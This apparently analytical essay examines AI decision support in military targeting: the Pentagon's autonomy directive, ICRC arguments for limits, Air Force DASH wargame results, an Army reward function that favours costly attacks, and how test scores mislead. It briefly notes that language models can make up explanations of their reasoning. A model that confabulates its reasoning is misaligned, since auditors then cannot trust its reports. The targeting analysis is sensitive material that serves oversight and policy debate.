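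The Pentagon's most specific rules are in Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the January 2023 revision the first major update since the department issued the directive in 2012. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and pass realistic tests. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive most of that review for urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023).

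Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks proposed plans. The boundary is slightly blurred because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose own software suggests targets to an operator. The directive therefore covers a launcher with such software, but not Maven, which passes target data to a separate artillery system.

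They think the exclusion rests on the mistaken assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. In their example, an analyst asks a system for ways to strike a target that is about to move. The only munition available in time has a larger blast radius. The system supplies a new estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh it against the risk that the target escapes. People make the decision, but the software has supplied the target, the option and the estimate, so even careful officers will reach the wrong answer if the estimate is far too low.

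Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning brings together many specialists, who check one another. AI may consider the same factors, he says, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision.

The gap also looks odd because the strictest review applies to a use of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) that nobody has publicly confirmed, and not to one that reportedly exists. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Palantir built one such model, Anthropic's Claude, into Maven.

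Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name an accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates or recommends the target. People would have to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers would have to review the software as a means or method of warfare. The Pentagon would also keep the models' written reasoning so that others could audit it. That reasoning is an imperfect basis for an audit because language models can make up their explanations, as Probasco and colleagues also warn. The technical failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe also come from experiments, and they cite no accident in the field caused by one. But their argument about the gap does not depend on those failures, since an out-of-date map could also corrupt the estimate of civilian harm.

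NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. In June Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including in cases involving systems that recommend targets. Gallego (2026) also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software chain from detection to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

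Congress has considered closing the gap by law. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that would "materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons. The Senate committee's version, as Liang describes it, is more detailed and would require adequate monitoring data for the people in control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Neither version had become law by 8 December, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill.

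### Rules for tools that change weekly

Supporters of quick fielding reply that such rules suit tanks and missiles, which stay much the same for years. NSPM-11 attributes slow adoption to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Unclear rules can also deter people from doing what the rules allow. Before the 2023 update, some Pentagon leaders treated the review in Directive 3000.09 as a "bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems at all, according to Lawfare.

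If a vendor updates a model every week and approval takes six months, the approved version is 26 updates old when users receive it. They must then work with outdated software or use an unapproved version. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* concedes that an AI system may need thousands of simulated runs, which can slow deployment, but considers the delay worthwhile given the harm a failure in combat could cause. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who was the service's chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions in time as the tools improve.

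This is a strong objection to slow approvals but a weaker one to testing. A staff that keeps its 1,000 labelled images can run each new version of the vehicle counter on them overnight and reject any update that does worse. The XVIII Airborne Corps did something similar when it tested continuously within its 90-day cycles. Weekly updates make testing more necessary, because last week's score is for software the staff no longer uses.

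Analysts need time to label images from a new region, and officers need exercises to learn when a tool fails. A sensible rule would match the wait before fielding to the stakes. A tool that drafts supply summaries could go into use after a day's checks, while one that nominates targets would wait for an exercise. In a sudden war, even that wait might do more harm than the errors it prevented. People who want tests first can accept a waiver in such a case, but they would want someone to record the errors so that the emergency produces evidence for the next decision.

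Testing also depends on funding for testers. The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then have to take longer over each system or test each one less.

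## The case for strict limits

Some people argue that a targeting tool could pass every test and still have no place in a decision to kill. Tests measure how often the tool is right, but supporters of strict limits worry more about the officer who receives the output and about how many attacks a headquarters makes once targets are easy to find.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, commissioned a report on decision support from Arthur Holland Michel, who also wrote the UNIDIR study on predictability. The ICRC published it with its own observations as *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), from the University of Southern Denmark, reviews the same debate. The two publications make four claims between them, and a reader can accept any one without the others.

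### Approval without judgement

Several people normally work on a target such as the missile launcher at the edge of the wood before anyone fires at it, and any of them can object. Holland Michel warns that a complex system can merge their separate steps into a single output, leaving the officer to approve or reject a finished plan. The officer's only decision is then whether to trust the system, and that decision gets harder as the system merges more steps.

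The output also shapes what the officer considers. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that a person who receives only one or a few options has trouble choosing any other. Suppose the software offers three ways to strike the launcher now. A careful officer may pick the one with the smallest blast and never consider waiting an hour for the truck to leave the village.

Supporters of strict limits cite a senior US targeting expert who told Bloomberg that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. This is one man's account, and it does not show that he approved any target wrongly. Forty-five seconds may be enough if analysts have already spent the morning on the target, and the original two minutes may have gone on copying coordinates. Experiments can measure how readily reviewers defer to software. But software can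 restrict a reviewer's options even without deference, because a sceptical officer cannot weigh a plan that never appears on the screen.

Relying on AI summaries is partly an old problem, because commanders have always relied on summaries that other people wrote. But a commander can ask a staff officer what the staff left out, and the officer can refuse to sign a bad plan.

### More inference, more assumptions

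According to Holland Michel, people who use these systems have to gauge the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in each output. Uncertainty comes from missing information, such as where a truck has gone since the last image. An assumption assigns a meaning to something the software can measure, such as treating a certain outline as a launcher. A bias is a systematic error that makes the system repeatedly wrong about the same kind of person or object.

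People can check the assumptions in older, hand-written software, such as the formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine learning system learns its assumptions from training data. It labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in that data, and nobody has written down which resemblances it relies on.

The ICRC contrasts two outputs. The first classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The second gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The first depends mostly on what the vehicle looks like, and an analyst can check it against the image. The second also depends on whose vehicle it is, what its crew intends, what counts as a threat and which result the commander wants. The officer cannot tell from the 85% figure which of these judgements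 it covers. If an output takes five steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time.

The ICRC says some civilians are more exposed to these errors than others, including people of a certain age and gender, people with disabilities, and people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police. A system that has learned to associate armed men at a roadblock with fighters is likely to misidentify police officers who set one up. The enemy will also try to deceive the system, and can do so without its operators noticing.

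Supporters of testing can partly answer this by testing the whole chain instead of the first step. That works when the output can be checked against a fact, such as whether the vehicle was a tank, but it works badly for "threat" and "best", where experienced officers may disagree even afterwards. Holland Michel also overstates one contrast by attributing machine learning's unpredictability to randomness in the models. Many language models do give different answers to the same question, but a trained image classifier normally gives the same image the same label. Its weakness is that it may give a slightly different image a different label.

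### One attack at a time

The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and that a technical indicator can never replace them. In its view, an officer who relies on one system's output alone to decide that something is a lawful target is unlikely to have met the duty to assess the available information.

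High average accuracy does not meet that duty either. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, and a detector correctly labels 95% of launchers and 95% of other vehicles. It flags 19 launchers and 499 harmless vehicles, so only about one flagged vehicle in 27 is a launcher.

Better software would improve that ratio, but the officer would still have to decide about one particular truck. If a drone could take a closer look within five minutes and the truck shows no sign of firing, the officer has to wait for the drone, however good the detector's record is. The record helps the officer judge how much doubt to start with, but not whether another check is possible or how much destroying this launcher is worth, a value that may change within hours as the battle moves.

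This is the firmest of the four claims because it follows from existing law. It is also fairly narrow, since officers can still use the software as long as they do not treat a score as a verdict. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help commanders assess the information they have.

### Easier targeting, more targeting

The rule against excessive harm applies to each attack separately. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who notes that the law of war explicitly permits many acts that cause incidental harm. A headquarters could therefore obey the law in every strike while total civilian deaths rise with the number of strikes.

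Greater accuracy may not make up for a faster pace of approvals. Suppose an officer approves 30 targets an hour and is wrong about 4% of them. If software halves the error rate but raises the pace to 80 an hour, wrong approvals rise from 1.2 an hour to 1.6.

A headquarters does not have to use its extra capacity, but there are reasons to think it would. People tend to act even when doing nothing would turn out better, which the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey call cognitive action bias. The ICRC cites US Army guidance from 2016 that recommends the opposite, "tactical patience", to reduce civilian casualties.

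There is little evidence for this fourth claim. Ammunition and political decisions also limit the number of strikes, and destroying more launchers may save civilians those launchers would have hit. Reports from Gaza describe both longer target lists and looser rules on whom to attack, so the effect of the software cannot be separated from the effect of the rules.

### Which limits, and who wants them

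Four kinds of limit would answer these worries, each at a different cost.

| Limit | What it would mean in a headquarters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded tasks | Software may describe and count, but not recommend attacks | Slower work against moving targets |
| Slower tempo | A minimum time for review, or a cap on approvals per officer | Some targets escape |
| No nomination of people | Software may list launchers and radars, but not individuals | Small against an army with heavy weapons, larger against a militia |
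| Duty to verify | A second source, independent of the software, before approval | Analysts' time, and sometimes no second source exists |

The ICRC supports time for deliberation and asks for systems whose outputs users can understand, challenge and check against another source. It urges particular caution about tools that recommend actions or make predictions, but does not ask states to ban them. It has gone further on autonomous weapons, proposing in 2021 to rule out those that target people. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists it among those calling for strict, legally binding rules. A ban on software that nominates people as targets would extend the 2021 proposal to systems that only advise.

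Nadibaidze and colleagues want practical guidance and training to keep human judgement at a high standard. They also want international rules, but leave open whether these should be binding law, standards that develop through practice, or both.

These differences come from a disagreement about what goes wrong. One view is that the problem is hurried review, which more time and a second source should mostly fix. The other is that a recommendation narrows an officer's thinking however long the review lasts, so only excluding the task from AI support will help. People who hold this second view would reject a tool that nominates targets even after it had done well in an exercise.

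### Where international talks stand

Until late 2024, UN talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Much of the wider discussion took place at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. The summits' declarations are not binding. The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which in 2024 adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, including decision support.

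The United States voted for that resolution, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against its successor. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by Reaching Critical Will, records the American delegation's objection that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The resolution still passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Klare (2026) reports that it led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to South Korea's government site in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

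The talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are slightly closer to producing rules. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. Reuters reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, described the outcome in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He said the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

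Even a strong treaty from these talks might not cover decision support. The conference's president told AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the next step is to work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. Software that gives an officer a target list could fall outside such a treaty, much as it falls outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A binding international rule specific to decision support is therefore not close, although the general law of war already applies to every attack that uses such software. Vestner and Cleobury, in *AI in the Military Domain*, expect joint progress to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant.

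### Objections and replies

Critics of strict limits object that the same software can protect civilians. It can find schools and hospitals near a target and estimate what a strike would do to a power plant. Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite early warnings that give civilians time to flee, and mine clearance in Ukraine, which the authorities plan using Palantir software. If such a tool is available and works, the duty to take feasible precautions may require a commander to use it.

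Supporters of limits can accept nearly all of this, because they object to software that proposes attacks. If that software mistakes a school for a warehouse, children may be killed, whereas a protective tool that mistakes a warehouse for a school delays a strike. But a protective tool can also miss a school, and hurried staff may take a map with no protected sites marked as clearance to fire. A duty to verify would have to cover that case as well.

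Critics of strict limits also cite errors people made without AI, including those at Belgrade and Kunduz. Holland Michel also reports the argument that software can counteract fatigue, stress and lapses in concentration. Supporters reply that human error is a reason to have software check people's decisions, not to have it nominate targets. But if trials showed that staffs using a nominating tool attacked fewer civilians than staffs without one, under the same conditions and over the same number of strikes, excluding the tool would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC's position would allow such a tool, provided people can challenge its output and have time to do so. A flat ban would exclude it, and supporters of the ban would have to defend the extra deaths on principle.

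The hardest objection to answer is that an enemy may ignore the limits and so find targets and fire first. Outsiders could rarely prove a violation, because the damage looks the same whether an analyst or a program chose the target. Supporters reply that armies must already follow the law of war even when their enemies break it, and that checking a target also saves missiles and prevents fire on friendly troops. How much a limit hinders an army depends on the time available. A staff planning to strike a house next week loses little by confirming who lives there. But a crew defending a city against incoming missiles may have seconds to choose which to intercept, and requiring long deliberation then could lead to the deaths of civilians the limit was meant to protect.

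## Whether faster planning means better decisions

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that AI decision support speeds up staff work. They disagree about what the speed is worth, partly because people use "faster" for three different gains: less time between a problem reaching the staff and a plan coming out, more plans for the commander to choose from, and a better approved plan. The quality of a plan depends on whether the aircraft can reach the target, whether the weapon will work on it, and who else the plan endangers. A tool can give the commander more plans sooner while the quality of the approved plan stays the same or drops.

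The best-known attempt to measure all three is a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

### How the Air Force ran the sprints

The Air Force held three sprints at an unclassified office in Las Vegas in April, July and September 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the service divides command work into 52 choices, and each sprint dealt with one. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first worked through a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases. Programmers watched them and spent up to two weeks writing software to help. The battle managers then fought similar but not identical battles with the new software.

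Comparing crews with themselves is sensible, but the run without software came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then director of operations at the squadron that hosts the sprints, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the sprints are experiments meant to discover things, unlike tests that people expect to pass.

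In April, four companies and an Air Force team wrote software to help American and Canadian crews decide which actions toward an object on the screen, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permitted and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official account, reported that crews using the software decided seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

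### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

The July sprint, DASH 2, was about choosing the best weapon for a target already identified. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and the crews could draw on Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools as well as aircraft. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) gives the official results. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as humans. For one tool, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

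In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the sprints, said the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten plans and the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said some of the software's plans would not have worked, such as one that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. A person would have considered the weather without being prompted. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron, told DefenseScoop that some experiments had gone wrong in this way because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data.

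The two accounts of DASH 2 are compatible, because "on par" does not specify how often either side was wrong. The only published validity figure from July is 70% for one tool, and the Air Force gave no comparable figure for the crews.

At the same error rate, producing more recommendations also means more bad ones to weed out. If 30% are invalid, a crew that writes 200 recommendations has 60 bad ones, while a tool that writes 6,000 has 1,800. The tools did rank their suggestions, so nobody had to read all 300 options for each problem, and a busy battle manager would probably look at only the top few. The most useful measure would therefore be how often the top-ranked suggestion was right, but the Air Force has not published it.

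Even estimates of the gain in speed vary by source. The software was 120 times as fast at producing a list of plans, according to General Claude's figures. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the gain at 400 times by also accounting for the software's longer list. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the sprints, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. He did not explain that figure, which may include the time people took to read the suggestions and pick one.

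The time saved depends on how long the crew spends checking the plans. If they need 30 seconds for each of ten plans, the whole process takes just over five minutes instead of 16, which is about three times as fast. But 30 seconds may be too little time to catch the errors. General Claude described them as subtle, and Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. To reject the infrared weapon, for example, someone has to know how it finds its target and what the sky is like there.

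### 97% against 48%

In September's DASH 3, seven teams of programmers worked with American, Canadian and British crews on complete courses of action. A commander may accept, change or reject a course of action, which is a proposed plan for reaching a military objective. For a bomber attack, it might include the route, the refuelling, the jamming of enemy radar and the timing of each. Some problems were routine, such as planning an air strike, while others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting.

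Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The crews typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. In April and July, the software had produced more plans than the crews at about the same accuracy, but this time its plans were also much better.

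The 97% is the best tool's score, though, while the 48% describes the crews in general. The official account gives no score for the average tool. The winner's score is likely to overstate its ability, because luck helps decide which tool wins. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being valid, at least one tool would score 93% or higher about two times in three. Luck on that scale could not produce a gap of 49 points, so the winning tool was very probably better than the crews at these problems.

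Part of the winning company's lead came from preparation. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company had cleaned up all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a war, messy new reports arrive every hour, and somebody would have to keep doing that work.

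The crews received about 20 pages of briefing documents before the experiment and had an hour to solve problems that cut across several services. Most knew only air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual performance data. The organisers deliberately put them under pressure, which is realistic. The shortage of specialists is less realistic, because a full headquarters can ask an electronic warfare officer or a naval liaison officer. The 48% is probably a fair measure of an overloaded air crew but too low for a full joint staff.

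The organisers simulated weather by hand, announcing airfield closures and delays as the battle went on. Finney said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one. Either way, the software did not have to work from full weather data, so the 97% does not show that it would now avoid July's infrared mistake.

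The Air Force calls these results initial and does not appear to have published a full report on any of the sprints. Outsiders do not know how many plans the evaluators scored, what counted as "viable", or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The fewer plans they scored, the less precise the figures are. If the crews wrote 25 plans and 12 were valid, for example, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 66%. The best tool would still have a higher success rate than the crews, but there would not be enough evidence to conclude that it was twice as good.

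The published score also covers the plans the software wrote, which may differ from the plans a crew would approve after revising them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Crews using the software might do better than either people or software alone if they correct the drafts' shortcomings, but worse than the best tool if they accept the drafts unchanged or alter parts that were right. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

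DASH 3 is therefore evidence only that good software, given clean and complete data, can plan faster and with fewer mistakes than an overloaded crew facing unfamiliar problems. That is valuable because a real war would overload many crews.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, which joined the tasks of the first three sprints into one chain. Software from one company recommended an action, software from another matched a weapon to it, and software from a third added the supporting aircraft and timing. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

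Sochia's team therefore had roughly eight to twelve minutes per tasking, including any checking. His account also includes a week of practice. In July Ohlund told reporters that data analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Neither account gives an error rate. Errors matter more when tools work in a chain, because a wrong choice of weapon leads the next tool to plan refuelling and escorts for a mission that cannot succeed.

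Another sprint followed in July to automate recommendations about targets and generate quick courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In the same article, Henley says that software measured each run with and without the companies' tools and immediately showed the results to crews and programmers. So the Air Force has the measurements, but the article gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

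In the same account, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems are closer to what commanders face but much harder to score. An evaluator can check whether a missile has the range to reach a target, but experienced evaluators may disagree about whether reaching it is worth risking a tanker aircraft.

AI models have improved a good deal since 2025, and tools built today would probably make fewer mistakes than tools written in two weeks that year. But better models alone would not fix the weather error, which came from missing data. There is also little evidence on how the tools change how staffs think. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the true effect of generative AI on human decision making is unexplored, even after several years of Army experiments with it.

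### What a plan's score leaves out

An Army prototype shows how a plan can score well even if a commander would reject it. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes software meant to give the leader of a small unit a recommended plan within six hours. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the most points. In the first experiments, a squad of about ten soldiers attacks an enemy squad in a simulation of a mock village at an Army training centre in California.

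The program earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed. It loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed and 5 if the whole squad dies. It also receives small rewards and penalties for movement, which this example ignores. A plan that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of the squad's ten soldiers earns 9.5 points and loses 4.5, for a total of 5, while a squad that stays where it is earns nothing. The same result with fewer losses would score higher, but if the program found no such plan, it would still recommend this attack over waiting, even though most leaders would want to wait.

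The list of rewards has no entry for civilians, even though the setting is a village. The simulation also cannot send a few soldiers or a drone ahead to scout, so none of its plans can include gathering more information first. As in DASH, the prototype leaves out the weather. The developers can fill these gaps in what is still an early prototype, and Corbett is open about most of them. But the gaps reflect choices about what to count, and a leader who receives only the finished plan cannot see those choices. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army warns of a similar problem when he cautions staffs against relying too heavily on quantitative measures when software generates their plans.

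Software that takes over the writing carries less of this risk. During a training rotation in Louisiana, staff officers of an Army brigade talked through a plan for 20 minutes while a transcription tool recorded them, according to the Modern War Institute. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's order. The tool could still garble a time or a grid reference, but the officers had thought through the plan themselves, so they could check the draft against their decisions.

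### From faster planning to more targets

Speed can do the most harm in target nomination, because a staff that finds targets faster can use the time it saves to find more of them.

Suppose a staff nominates 100 targets by hand. Five are mistakes, such as a farmer's truck listed as a launcher, and reviewers catch four of them, so one wrong target gets through. Then the staff adopts software that nominates 1,000 targets in the same time, with the same 5% error rate. The reviewers now have a tenth of the time for each target and catch only 40% of the mistakes, so 30 of the 50 wrong targets get through.

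The table adds a better tool that is wrong only 1% of the time. It assumes that reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Situation | Nominations | Wrong | Caught | Wrong but approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, careful review | 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Tool, hurried review | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Better tool, hurried review | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.6% |
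| Better tool, careful review | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Better tool, careful review, same number of targets | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

With the first tool, the error rate per approved target roughly triples. With the better tool and hurried reviewers, the rate falls from 1.0% to 0.6%, but the number of wrong targets approved rises from one to six. Careful reviewers of the long list still approve two wrong targets. Both the error rate and the number of wrong approvals fall only in the last row, where there is one wrong approval for every five lists of 100.

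Whether the rate or the total matters more depends on what would have happened without the tool. Suppose the war required strikes on all 1,000 targets, and the staff would have worked through them by hand over ten weeks. The old process would have let through ten wrong targets, so six is an improvement, and the enemy's launchers are destroyed sooner. But suppose 900 of the targets are on the list only because the tool made them easy to find. Then there are six mistaken strikes, when the old process would have led to one. The commander would have to show that destroying the extra targets was worth the additional harm.

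People who quote the tool's error rate are usually thinking of the first case, while those who count civilian deaths are thinking of the second. A headquarters could find out which case applies by recording how many targets it nominated before it had the tool and why the list grew.

### When saved time goes into checking

Staff can use the time that software saves to do much more checking. Suppose finding and documenting a target takes 30 minutes by hand, and a careful review takes five. A list of 100 targets then needs 50 hours of preparation and a little over eight hours of review. If software takes over the preparation and staff spend all of that time on review, they can give each target 35 minutes, or keep the five-minute review and handle 700 targets. With 1,000 targets, they have three and a half minutes for each, and less if staff are cut or assigned other work.

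Staff are most likely to spend the time they save on checking when something outside the staff limits the number of decisions. A brigade needs only one order for an operation, however quickly it can write one. An air headquarters has a fixed number of aircraft, so faster planning cannot add many missions, and planners can use the spare hours to compare options or keep the target list open longer. In these cases the tool mostly adds options for the same decision, which take time to read but do not lead to extra attacks.

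Target lists are less limited. Ammunition caps the number of strikes, but a well-supplied army can nominate many more targets than it used to. Commanders may also want faster planning so that they can handle more targets. In the official account of DASH 2, Ohlund told Henley that the output would let commanders carry out several kill chains (the steps from finding a target to striking it) at once. Sochia's team in MASH likewise used its saved time to complete more taskings. Both uses of the speed make sense when many real threats appear together, but neither leaves more time to check each one.

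Extra time also helps only if reviewers have information to check the plan against. A crew in DASH 3 that received a plan in one minute instead of 19 had 18 minutes to spare. If the screen did not show the cloud over the target, the crew could have spent all that time checking the plan and still approved the wrong weapon.

An enemy with similar software will also act faster, so both sides may be short of time. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article for the US Army War College, warns that predictive systems can still be deceived and can fail to foresee rare events, and that two opposing systems reacting to each other could set off a runaway crisis. White is writing about software that acts on its own predictions, and proposes that commanders set confidence thresholds and automatic cut-offs before the fighting starts. A commander could also set limits for target review in advance,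 deciding how much time each target gets and how many targets the list may hold. For the staff in the example, that would mean five minutes per target and no more than 700 targets, unless the commander brings in more reviewers.

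## How well tests predict image recognition and language models in the field

The harm a faster target list does depends on the tool's error rate. A headquarters gets that rate from tests, and the rate is useful only if the software makes mistakes about as often in the war as it did in the tests. Testers can often check this for image recognition, but they mostly can't yet for language models that give advice in a crisis.

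### What a test score assumes

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe machine learning as fitting a curve through points. Developers supply examples with the right answers, and the software adjusts a very flexible curve until it passes close to them. The curve is usually about right where the examples lie close together. Where they are far apart, they don't constrain the curve and it can be badly wrong, yet the software still returns an answer. Developers can't work out from theory in advance how accurate the model will be, so they set some examples aside before training and count the model's errors on those afterwards.

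The number of errors a model makes on set-aside examples predicts its errors on new images only if the new images resemble the old ones. The set-aside examples come from the same collection as the training examples. A launcher detector trained without pictures of snow can therefore score 95% on pictures taken in July, but that score doesn't show how well it works in snow. This difference between training images and new ones is called distribution shift, and war causes it constantly. Crews drape nets over their launchers, burnt-out vehicles pile up beside the roads, and an army that loses a satellite switches to drone pictures taken from a lower angle. Developers normally freeze a model before they deploy it, as Stadelmann and colleagues point out, so it cannot adjust to these changes until someone retrains it on new pictures.

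A score can also mislead when it measures accuracy per image but the decision depends on many images. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that classifies 95% of individual images correctly but needs up to 30 images of each item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The chance is lower if errors on images of the same item occur together, as they often do. Even so, staff searching 30 satellite images of a forest should expect many more false alarms than "95% accurate" suggests.

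### Precision, recall and thresholds

Accuracy figures also mix two kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of real launchers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are launchers. The detector in the earlier example flagged 19 of a region's 20 launchers along with 499 harmless vehicles, so its recall is 95% but its precision is under 4%.

Precision depends on how common launchers are as well as on the detector. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 trucks, the same detector would flag 475 launchers and 25 trucks, for a precision of 95%. A supplier could honestly report that figure, but a headquarters could infer almost nothing from it about precision in its own region, where the ratio of launchers to trucks may be different.

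Staff can trade recall for precision by moving the confidence threshold. The model gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the screen shows only objects that score above the threshold. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical. The last column assumes five minutes of review per detection.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Other vehicles flagged | Recall | Precision | Review time |
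|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 499 | 95% | 4% | 43 hours |
| 0.80 | 16 | 64 | 80% | 20% | 7 hours |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 67% | 1¼ hours |

The best threshold depends on the job. A convoy planning a route might use 0.50, because driving around a harmless truck is a minor inconvenience. A staff with one spare analyst and an hour to find a target might use 0.95 and accept missing half the launchers.

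Staff choose the threshold from test results, so it can be unsuitable when field data differ from the test data. If snow lowers the scores of real launchers, a threshold of 0.80 that used to find 16 of them may find only eight. The screen will show only fewer detections, which could also mean that the enemy has left. Staff also can't read a score of 0.80 as an 80% chance that the label is right unless somebody has checked that the scores match how often labels are right.

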